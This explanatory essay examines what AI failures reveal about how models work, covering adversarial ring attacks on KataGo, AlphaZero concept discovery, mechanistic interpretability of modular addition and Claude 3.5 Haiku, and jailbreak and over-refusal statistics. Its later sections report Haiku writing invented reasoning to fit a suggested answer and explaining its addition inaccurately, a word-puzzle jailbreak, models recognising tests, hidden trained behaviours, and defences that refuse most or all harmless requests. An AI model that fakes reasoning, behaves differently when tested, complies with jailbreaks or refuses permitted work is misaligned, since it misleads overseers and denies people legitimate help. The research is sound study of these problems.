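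People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the same server, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional would almost never lose with that advantage. Other people have since used the attack against several other Go programs.

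An expert on the team also examined ten games that KataGo won. In every one, KataGo had again built a ring or a shape one stone short of a ring. In four games, the adversary missed a chance to capture it. In the other six, KataGo broke out, but usually with moves it might have played anyway to finish off a won game. So these wins were poor evidence that KataGo could detect the danger. An early, weaker version of KataGo resisted one of the attacks better than later versions did, apparently because it played so many unnecessary defensive moves.

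More search helps KataGo but doesn't fully protect it. The expert picked ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But an adversary trained against deeper search sets up its attacks further in advance. In five positions from games against a stronger KataGo, KataGo still chose a losing move every time, even with a billion visits.

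Anyone who saw only these games would badly misjudge how often KataGo loses. It came out in 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it for years without anyone exploiting the weakness, as far as Wang and colleagues know. The win rates in the table measure how reliably a determined opponent can beat KataGo, not how often it goes wrong in ordinary use.

### One stone apart

The lost games suggested that rings were the problem, but a lost position differs from a won one in many ways, so Wang and colleagues built matched comparisons. They took a position from a real game in which KataGo's ring was already doomed and changed the colour of one stone so that the ring no longer closed. This altered the score by at most one point and didn't affect the best next move, any group's liberties, or which groups would survive. Many versions of KataGo still gave the two boards very different evaluations.

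They then compared the network's internal values on the two boards. The main part of the network has about 40 layers, each with 256 channels, which are grids with one value for every point on the board. In layer 25 the values were fairly similar. In layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board, and the same channels stood out in two other pairs of positions. When Wang and colleagues moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, those channels did not stand out. So the channels seem to respond to whether a ring is closed.

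The channels at layer 26 may not be where the error begins. Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo with a later version that had practised on ring positions. The two versions differed in those same channels, but they had already begun to diverge strongly around layer 21. The comparison covers only a handful of positions, and it shows which values change with the ring but not whether they cause the bad evaluation. An ablation, which switches off part of a network to see what stops working, could help settle that, and Wang and colleagues suggest the layer 26 channels as a place to intervene.

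### Counting around a ring

David Wu, who created KataGo, has proposed an explanation based on its convolutional network, in which each layer combines values only from neighbouring points. To judge a large group, the network has to pass information along it one step at a time, which Wu compares to a game of telephone.

Suppose the values at one stone record three liberties further east, and the stone has one liberty of its own. The next layer can then record four liberties for the stone to its west. Other channels can count in the opposite direction. If the group branches like a tree, every path ends and the total is right. If the group forms a ring, the count can keep going round. A count that goes round a ring with four liberties three times will reach twelve, and a group that is about to die will look very safe. The same thing could happen with eyes.

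Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and the training data contain many examples. Large rings are very rare. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu estimates that the simple method works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. Even when it miscounts, the group is often safe. Training would therefore give the network almost no incentive to learn a harder method that handles rings. If Wu is right, KataGo uses a shortcut that its successes in normal games could not have revealed.

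Wu is more than 70% confident that this explanation captures the main reason, even if some details are wrong. Some informal evidence supports it. When Wu edited many of the troublesome positions to break the ring while keeping the group inside surrounded, the error went away. Wu also tested three independently trained programs, Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, and all of them badly misjudged rings. When KataGo's developers started a few tenths of a percent of its practice games from ring positions, its evaluations of many such positions changed greatly within two months.

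One commenter doubted the theory because KataGo can solve simpler problems where a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supports the theory, because KataGo solves those problems when there is no large ring and fails when there is one. Wu seems right, because the failures alone would have fit several explanations, including trouble with interior liberties, and the successes ruled out some of them.

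But these tests support only part of the hypothesis. They show that closed rings trigger the error and that practice on rings reduces it. We would expect the same results if the network did no double counting and rings were simply unfamiliar to it, so the tests barely favor either explanation. Nobody seems to have tested the counting itself, which would require finding the count inside the network and checking whether it grows as information travels around the ring.

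A hand-written routine already gives KataGo's network liberty counts, so the network is less likely to be simply miscounting liberties. Miscounting eyes would be a better explanation, and also a more serious error, because a group with two eyes is safe whatever surrounds it.

### Three failed defences

If we understood the cause well, we might expect to be able to remove it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was the extra practice on ring positions that KataGo's developers had already introduced. The second was an arms race of nine rounds, in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the third, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which any point on the board can draw directly on information from any other.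 Each time, they trained a new adversary against the defended program:

| Defended program | Visits per move | New ring attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring practice, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with ring practice, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did work against attacks that the programs had practised on. For example, the original adversary won none of 400 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that used search. The new adversaries won with rings of a different size or position, or with a different group inside. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but what KataGo had learned about one variant did not carry over well to the next. The defences also made new attacks take more resources. One adversary beat the nine-round KataGo in 81% of games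 at 512 visits, but in only 4% at 4,096. The tests included no version of KataGo newer than May 2024, so they do not show how later versions would do.

Tseng and colleagues also found a trick that doesn't involve rings. KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board forbids the recapture. In comments on *Beyond the Board*, a LessWrong post about the work, Wu reports that the network's outputs in these positions did not change under different versions of the rule, although the rule decides who wins. Wu's best guess is that the network has overgeneralised, because the same shape is harmless in most real games. This is another matched comparison, and a very clean one, because only the rule differs.

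The vision transformer gave the most important result for Wu's hypothesis. Tseng and colleagues trained it entirely on its own games and estimate that it plays at the level of top professionals with 32,768 visits. According to the project's page *Vision transformer*, it won two of three games against professionals, though in one of those wins its opponent had agreed to avoid an opening that the transformer handled badly. The transformer still misjudges rings, even on an 11-by-11 board. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

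Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution does not cause the weakness. They suspect either learning by self-play or deep learning more generally, but do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the weakness. An earlier experiment also suggested that convolution was not the cause. In the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, the team reports that convolutional networks with a wider view in each layer did no better, although those networks had learned from old KataGo games, which makes the result harder to interpret.

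The transformer has the weakness without using convolution, so convolution cannot be the general explanation. Wu could still be right about what happens inside KataGo, because two networks can fail on the same positions for different reasons. Wu had also said beforehand that a transformer might or might not have the problem, so neither result would have refuted the theory. But the theory was attractive largely because it explained why so many programs share the weakness, and it has lost much of that appeal.

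Ju, Wu (a different Wu) and colleagues (2024) provide evidence about the other suspected cause in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They trained two Go networks on a million games between strong human players, one purely convolutional and the other with both convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, they put the chance of a successful ring attack at 70.44% for the convolutional network and 23.91% for the mixed one. So the network's design seems to affect how bad the problem is. But the convolutional network had the weakness without any self-play, which suggests that self-play isn't necessary for it either.

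These programs all saw very few large rings in training, whether they learned from their own games or from people's. Wu puts more weight on this in comments on *Beyond the Board*, arguing that a fight over a ring can go in a huge number of ways and that what a network learns from ordinary fights does not carry over to them well enough. This would explain why every defence fails against a new variant. It is probably the best-supported part of Wu's account, but it does little to show which calculation goes wrong.

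Wu also points out that an adversary that has found one weakness gains little by looking for others, so it settles somewhat arbitrarily on one or two and exploits them repeatedly. A thousand games lost to a single adversary may therefore reveal only one or two flaws, which may not be the most important ones.

### Finding new ideas in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. McGrath and colleagues showed in 2022 that its network represents many concepts that human players use. They used probes, simple models trained to read a given concept from a network's internal values, so the method could find only concepts that people had already named.

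In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, later published in PNAS), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people had not named. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, chose different moves. These positions are diagnostic in a sense, because they separate what the stronger version has learned from what the weaker one had already learned.

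AlphaZero's search examines many lines of play, meaning sequences of moves and replies. Schut and colleagues assumed that it prefers one line to another because of some concept, and that the network represents the concept as a direction v in the space of its internal values. If z is the list of internal values for a position, then v · z measures how strongly the concept is present. They looked for the simplest v that scores the preferred line at least as high as the worse line at every step t:

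minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Here z⁺ comes from the line AlphaZero chose and z⁻ from one that its search rated lower. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute sizes of the entries in v, and making it small pushes most of them to zero. (Read literally, a v made entirely of zeros would satisfy this, so in practice the method has to demand some minimum gap.)

Suppose the layer had only three values, which were (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) on the chosen line and (0.2, 0.4, 0.5) on the worse one. Then v = (1, 0, 0) would separate the lines, with scores of 0.8 and 0.2, so the first value would be a candidate for the concept. The real layer has 16,384 values, and many directions could separate one pair of lines. Schut and colleagues therefore added more worse lines, branching off at later moves, and v had to satisfy the inequality for all of them. For plans meant to prevent something,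 they reversed the inequality.

The researchers first tried the method on concepts with known labels. For example, the directions they found for standard strategic themes ranked 90% to 92% of new examples correctly. Pushing the network's internal values towards the direction for a theme also made AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme. This is good evidence that the network uses these directions, although it comes from familiar themes rather than the new concepts.

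Many of the directions found this way might be familiar ideas or accidents of one position, so each had to pass two filters:

- **Teachability.** Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions showing the concept. They trained it to imitate AlphaZero on some of those positions and tested it on others. It had to improve more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
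- **Novelty.** They took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and recorded the network's internal values for each set. They then tried to rebuild v from the main patterns in each set. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's patterns always rebuilt it more accurately, however many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

Less than 2% of the candidates survived both filters. The novelty filter is weaker than its name suggests, because it compares v with AlphaZero's internal representations of a sample of human games. An idea that some players know well could still pass if it seldom appears in their games.

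### Teaching the grandmasters

Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of these concepts: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the lines AlphaZero had calculated for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

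The published percentages fit 12 puzzles per stage for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, which gives these scores:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In one of the ideas they had to learn, White wants to put a bishop on e3 and can do so at once. AlphaZero instead moves it to g5 first, which tempts Black to chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. This seemingly pointless detour makes Black's king less safe. In one line, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, but the same sacrifice loses if Black's pawn has not moved to h6. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

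All four players improved, but the evidence that they learned specific concepts is fairly weak. The fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before. If each player had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in sixteen. Schut and colleagues describe no control group of players who studied other positions or just practised, although they made that comparison for the student network. They acknowledge that puzzle difficulty may have varied, so the later puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have picked up AlphaZero's general style, such as giving up material for space and active pieces, without learning any particular concept.

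The marking also has problems, because a move could be as good as AlphaZero's and still count as wrong. Some grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the later puzzles but chose a different one, so the scores may understate what they learned. Results also varied between concepts. For one concept, a player found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but missed it in a later one.

### What each method would have missed

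Studying KataGo's best moves would almost certainly not have revealed its trouble with rings. Large rings rarely come up in its normal games, and Schut and colleagues' method relies on the program's own search to determine which line is better. In the five ring positions where a billion visits still led to a losing move, the method would have treated the blunder as the better line and looked for the concept behind it. The method can extract what a program has learned, but an outside judge has to check whether it is true.

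Training an adversary would be a poor way to find AlphaZero's chess ideas. An adversary is rewarded only for beating one opponent, so it learns to exploit that opponent's mistakes. Its games would show little about why the opponent plays well the rest of the time.

Both studies also needed successes and failures together. KataGo's losses drew attention to rings, but the broken rings it judged correctly showed that the closed shape mattered. AlphaZero's best moves could have been explained in many ways until Schut and colleagues compared them with worse lines. The chess example with the pawn on h6 works much like the Go positions one stone apart, because one small change reverses the verdict and shows what it depends on.

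The claim about KataGo is much better established. It rests on thousands of games, several independent programs, and pairs of positions that differ by a single stone, whereas the claim that grandmasters learned new concepts rests on 11 more correct answers out of 52. The attack on KataGo is also better evidence that people can learn from a machine. Pelrine learned a new strategy from the adversary's games and used it to win 14 games out of 15. Those were wins under the rules of Go, whereas the grandmasters' answers counted as correct when they matched the chess program's.

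## Looking inside working language models and breaking them on purpose

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains in detail how a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, gets its answers. The model made no mistakes, so it could not be studied through them. Its only task was modular addition. This is addition on a clock face, where counting starts again from zero after a fixed number of steps. On a clock with 113 positions, 100 + 20 gives 7.

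There are 12,769 pairs of numbers to add on such a clock, and Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them. On the remaining 8,900 or so, its average loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. The loss on one pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer, so a single wrong answer would have a loss of at least 0.69. The losses on all the remaining pairs add up to about 0.002, so the network must have got every one right.

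### Addition by rotation

The network turns each number into an angle. The arithmetic is easier to follow on a clock with seven positions, where 5 + 4 equals 2.

1. One step round this clock is 51.4 degrees, so 5 becomes 257.1 degrees and 4 becomes 205.7 degrees. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4.
2. It combines them using the rule cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching rule for sines. The results are −0.22 and 0.97, which belong to an angle of 102.9 degrees, or two steps.
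3. It scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and 102.9 degrees. The answer 2 scores 1, the highest possible. The answers 1 and 3 come next, with 0.62.

A lead of 0.38 is enough here, but on a clock with 113 positions the best wrong answer would score 0.998. So the network repeats the calculation with the numbers going round the circle at different speeds, and adds up the scores. On the small clock, doubling the speed drops the answers 1 and 3 to −0.22. Over both speeds, the right answer then totals 2 and the best wrong answer only 0.40. The real network uses five speeds, and its score for an answer c to the sum a + b is roughly

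Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

where αₖ is the weight that the network gives to each speed.

Nanda and colleagues found this by looking for regular patterns in the network's weights and internal values. The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and 433 of its 512 neurons closely follow a single speed. A cosine and a sine for each of the five speeds make ten directions in the space of internal values. The researchers then tested this account with ablations:

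| Change to the network | Average loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' values | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five speeds in the final scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Random guessing would give a loss of 4.73, so the last change destroyed the network's ability to add. That failure alone shows only that the ten directions are necessary. The two changes above it are better evidence that the account is complete. If Nanda and colleagues had missed an important part of the mechanism, deleting everything outside their account should have made the network worse, but the network improved slightly.

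The correct sums could not have revealed any of this. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Zhong and colleagues named this algorithm the clock and found that networks can also learn a different one, the pizza, or run several algorithms in parallel. A network is about equally likely to produce a correct sum whichever algorithm it uses.

The network began to learn a general method long before its errors on the test pairs fell. It soon got every training pair right, but it did badly on the test pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of late jump grokking. The errors alone suggested that the network had only memorised its training pairs until the jump. But when Nanda and colleagues applied their ablations to earlier stages of training, they found that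 the rotation method had been forming since about pass 1,400. For the next 8,000 passes, the loss on training and test pairs hardly changed, while removing the five speeds did more and more damage to the network's answers on the training pairs. The jump came later, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

### Failures that the experimenter makes

An ablation that stops a network working is also a failure, compared with what the network could do before. Its advantage over a natural failure is that the experimenter knows exactly what changed. But the experimenter has to replace the removed values with something, and the choice affects the result. Nanda and colleagues also removed a connection that carries information past the neurons. Setting it to zero raised the loss to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷, while setting it to its average value raised the loss to 7.3 × 10⁻⁷. Accuracy did not change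 in either case, so an experimenter who measured only accuracy would have found no failure.

In activation patching, the replacement values come from another prompt. Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", but fails when "Dallas" is replaced with an invented name. A researcher runs both prompts, copies the internal values at one place from the successful run into the failing one, and checks whether "Austin" comes back. If the probability of "Austin" is 0.80 on the original prompt and 0.02 on the altered one, and the copied values raise it to 0.60, the copy restores 74% of the difference. Repeating this at every layer and word shows where the model holds the information it needs. This is a matched comparison inside the network, because the altered prompt's runs with and without the copy differ only in the values that the researcher copied.

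Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed how easily ablation can mislead in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated an old microprocessor running three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and disabled its transistors one at a time. Disabling some transistors stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. Because engineers designed the chip, we know that these transistors carry out simple operations any program can use, and that the other two games happened not to need them. A neuroscientist who saw the same result with brain cells might wrongly conclude that the cells were "for" Donkey Kong.

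The same mistake is easy to make with a language model. If removing some part stops the model from naming capital cities but doesn't affect the other abilities tested, the part may still do something more general that the other tests didn't require. This mistake is less likely in the account of modular addition, because Nanda and colleagues worked out what the parts compute before removing any.

Networks can also make up for a missing part. Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer often compensated. They called this the hydra effect. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so might have explained the effect. Suppose part A adds 3 points to the score of the right answer and part B adds 1. If B adds 3 points once A is gone,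 the total falls only from 4 to 3, and A seems to have added just 1 point. So a part may matter a lot even if the model still succeeds without it.

### Tracing an answer through Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing successes and failures directly. It applies one method to right and wrong answers from the same model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model released in October 2024. The method, which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* introduces, produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps by which a model gets from a particular prompt to the next word of its answer.

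To make one, the researchers first train a replacement model that uses 30 million features to approximate what the original model's neurons do. They use features instead of neurons because the neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, perhaps through superposition. Only a few features are active at a time, and many of them correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature influences later features and the answer. They then delete the weak influences and group similar features by hand.

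The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppress or activate features inside Haiku itself and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. They label and group the features before measuring the effects, which guards against fitting the explanation to the results. The intervention method forces some changes inside the model to match the graph, so the researchers give most weight to changes in what Haiku writes.

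Haiku correctly completes the sentence about Dallas with "Austin". It could do this by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or by using a memorised shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin", and there was also a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

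The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Haiku answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said Dallas. The two-step account predicted this wrong answer, whereas a model relying only on a memorised link would have kept answering "Austin".

In another test, Haiku had to write the second line of a rhyming couplet after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, although Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise and choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made Haiku write a line that led up to "habit". When the researchers activated features for a chosen word in 25 randomly selected poems,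 Haiku ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, so either Haiku doesn't always plan or the method sometimes misses the plan.

Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimates that the sum is about 92, the other uses the memorized fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it gave the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one, and adding the tens. So the sum was a success, but the explanation was a failure if judged by how accurately it described the calculation.

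This should make us careful about inferring a model's method from its wrong answers. A wrong answer can help us narrow down the possible methods only if the right one is among those we are considering. Nothing in the graph resembles carrying, so if Haiku had answered 85, the more likely cause would be a bad estimate of the sum's size. A teacher would probably have diagnosed a forgotten carry.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't ask for a sum. In a list of scientific references, Haiku used it to predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1995, the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998. A test of only arithmetic questions would have missed this use, much as three video games were too few to show what a transistor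 does.

Two more findings came from good answers. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Haiku used largely the same features for the meaning and separate ones for the language. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in each language. They also described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the condition wasn't in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, Haiku instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile system, another diagnosis it had represented internally.

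### A familiar name and an invented fact

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they present false information as true. Here, Haiku should answer when it has the information and otherwise decline. Lindsey and colleagues began with two cases in which it did so. When they asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answered basketball. When they asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it apologised and replied that it could find no record of such a person.

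The graphs suggested that declining is the default. Features for "can't answer" become active whenever a user asks a question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. If the model recognises a name, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features. The researchers tested this by activating the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin. Haiku then named a sport, apparently at random, and in one case answered chess.

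They next looked at a hallucination they had not induced. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave a famous one that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, it declined. On the Karpathy question, several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. Familiarity with Karpathy's name seems to have led Haiku to answer as if it could recall one of his papers.

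This is probably a real cause of the error, but not the whole explanation. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan, although the account suggests it might have been. The researchers also had to push the features well beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects, and they conclude they had found only part of the mechanism. One false citation can't show how many hallucinations begin with a familiar name.

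### Where errors helped

Five of the findings did not depend on the model making a mistake on its own: the two-step reasoning, the planned rhymes, the parallel routes in addition, the shared features across languages and the internal diagnosis. The researchers still had to change the model's behaviour, and some of the resulting outputs were wrong by ordinary standards. These deliberate failures were important, but the researchers first used graphs of good answers to find where to intervene.

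In the hallucination case, successes and failures were closer to equally informative. The successful answers about Jordan and Batkin had already revealed the mechanism, and a researcher could have used them to predict that a half-familiar name would cause errors. The Karpathy error confirmed that this happens without any tampering. Without it, we would know only that researchers can force Haiku to invent an answer.

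One finding depended on an error. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly, and told it that someone had already got a final answer of 4. The last step was to multiply by 5, so Haiku divided 4 by 5, wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and presented this as a calculation. On a similar problem that required the square root of 0.64, it did the real calculation. When the researchers varied the suggested answer, the invented reasoning changed to match it, while the real calculation always gave the correct result. The written steps looked much alike in both cases. Graphs of the model doing honest arithmetic would not have shown that it can also work backwards from an answer it has been given, and comparing the two cases made the difference clear.

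The method can also be worse at explaining errors than successes. A graph contains only the features that were active, but many errors happen because a feature failed to activate. The study includes a jailbreak in which a word puzzle hid the dangerous part of a request, and Haiku partly complied. The graph showed how Haiku assembled the hidden word letter by letter, but not why its refusal features stayed inactive after it wrote the word. The researchers guessed that Haiku had not yet connected the word with the request for instructions. When they activated a feature representing the two together, Haiku could refuse immediately, which supports the guess.

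All of these comparisons come from a selected group of cases. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They published the cases that worked and describe them as a biased sample. Selection depended on whether the method worked, so both correct and wrong answers could drop out because the graph was unreadable. If wrong answers tend to involve messier calculations, they would drop out more often. The one-quarter figure covers all prompts together, so it doesn't show whether that happened.

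### Tracing errors to their causes in 2026

Researchers have since built quicker ways to find out what was happening inside a model when it misbehaved. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One turns a set of internal values into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the values from the description alone. The description must carry information for the reconstruction to be accurate, but the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. The researchers therefore checked their findings with independent methods.

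These descriptions helped Anthropic diagnose unwanted behaviour while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They also revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test, although nothing in its output indicated this. Good behaviour in those cases is weaker evidence about ordinary use, so the descriptions help in interpreting successes as well as failures.

Simpler methods sometimes work as well. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda discusses Anthropic's earlier work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being evaluated. He says the method that worked was taking the difference in internal values between a single pair of prompts. This simple matched comparison needs no replacement model or graph.

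In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) take a model that has been further trained to have a hidden behaviour and compare each of its neurons with the same neuron in the original model. Because the original lacks the behaviour, the neurons that changed are good candidates for its cause, and they helped an auditor identify the behaviour.

Shone and Dunlap also examined unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Developers judge it partly by whether the model now gets questions about that knowledge wrong, so a wrong answer counts as a success. On a set of cybersecurity questions, most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This supports the warning from Argyle and colleagues that a failure is not enough to show that a capacity is absent. The warning matters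 in practice because someone might recover knowledge that a developer believes is gone.

### How far a complete explanation is from reach

Researchers came close to explaining the modular addition network completely, but it had only one layer and one task. In Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found that even simple answers involved great complexity, with several mechanisms cooperating or competing on almost every prompt. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from full explanation as its main focus over the past year. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that completely explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, which Smith, Nanda and colleagues explain in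 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

The change makes failures central to the work. Lindsey wants interpretability to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens and to find the causes of past incidents. This is urgent partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so reading what a model writes may reveal less about why it acted. Anthropic already runs monitors on its deployed models, based on tools that translate internal values into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

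The team chose to study failures because they do harm and need explaining, so this work doesn't show that failures reveal more about a model's internals. Even an incomplete explanation of one failure can be useful, since a developer may only need to know which piece of training to change.

Cammarata is more hopeful about understanding whole networks. From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Neurons that seem to respond to unrelated text have often expanded from a narrower pattern. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". If this is right, researchers could study the network directly and avoid the errors that a replacement model introduces.

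But understanding the neurons is only part of the task. Most neurons in the modular addition network followed a single speed, and Nanda and colleagues still had to work out how the network combined them into an answer. A large language model has far more neurons and performs many more tasks. Cammarata reports mostly understanding a redesigned image network, which is much harder to understand than the modular addition network but far simpler than a frontier language model.

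## What jailbreaks show about refusal

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, such as for help building a bomb. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. By the developer's standard, a model fails if it answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

A model learns to refuse after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. Developers usually begin by training the model to imitate example conversations, some containing refusals. Then they collect alternative replies, label which are better, and train the model to produce the better ones more often. According to *SG-Bench* (2024), a test of how well safety training carries over to new tasks, most safety training happens at this later stage, through data that favour harmless replies.

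This training rewards refusals regardless of why the model refuses. A model could learn to work out whether a request would cause harm, or it could learn that words like "bomb" and "kill" usually come before a refusal. Both models would refuse to help build a bomb, so we can't tell them apart by that refusal. A harmless question about how to kill a frozen computer program is a better test, because only the word-matching model should refuse it.

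### Why safety training fails

*Jailbroken* (2023) proposed two explanations for jailbreaks. One is that helpfulness and safety can conflict. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse, and a jailbreak can exploit the model's tendency to follow instructions to keep it from refusing. The other is that safety training doesn't cover everything the model learned in pretraining, so the model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse.

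Wrong refusals of harmless requests provide separate evidence of a conflict between helpfulness and safety. If the two conflict, training that blocks more jailbreaks should also cause more wrong refusals. One reason to expect this, given in the survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), is that developers typically compress people's judgements of a reply into a single score, so improving one quality can make another worse. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B after different kinds of extra safety training, measuring both successful jailbreaks and wrong refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

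| Extra training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Imitating refusals | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| Preference training | 6.7% | 48.8% |
| RepBend, which reshapes internal values | 7.8% | 87.8% |
| HARC, the researchers' own method | 9.2% | 3.5% |

The middle three rows show the conflict, but HARC reduced both kinds of failure, so the conflict seems to depend on how developers train a model. On another set of harmless requests, though, HARC's wrong refusals rose slightly, from 7.4% to 8.1%. On a second model, Qwen-2.5-7B, RepBend was the best defence in the comparison if only harmful answers are counted. It let through only 1.9% of jailbreaks, but it refused every harmless request in both sets.

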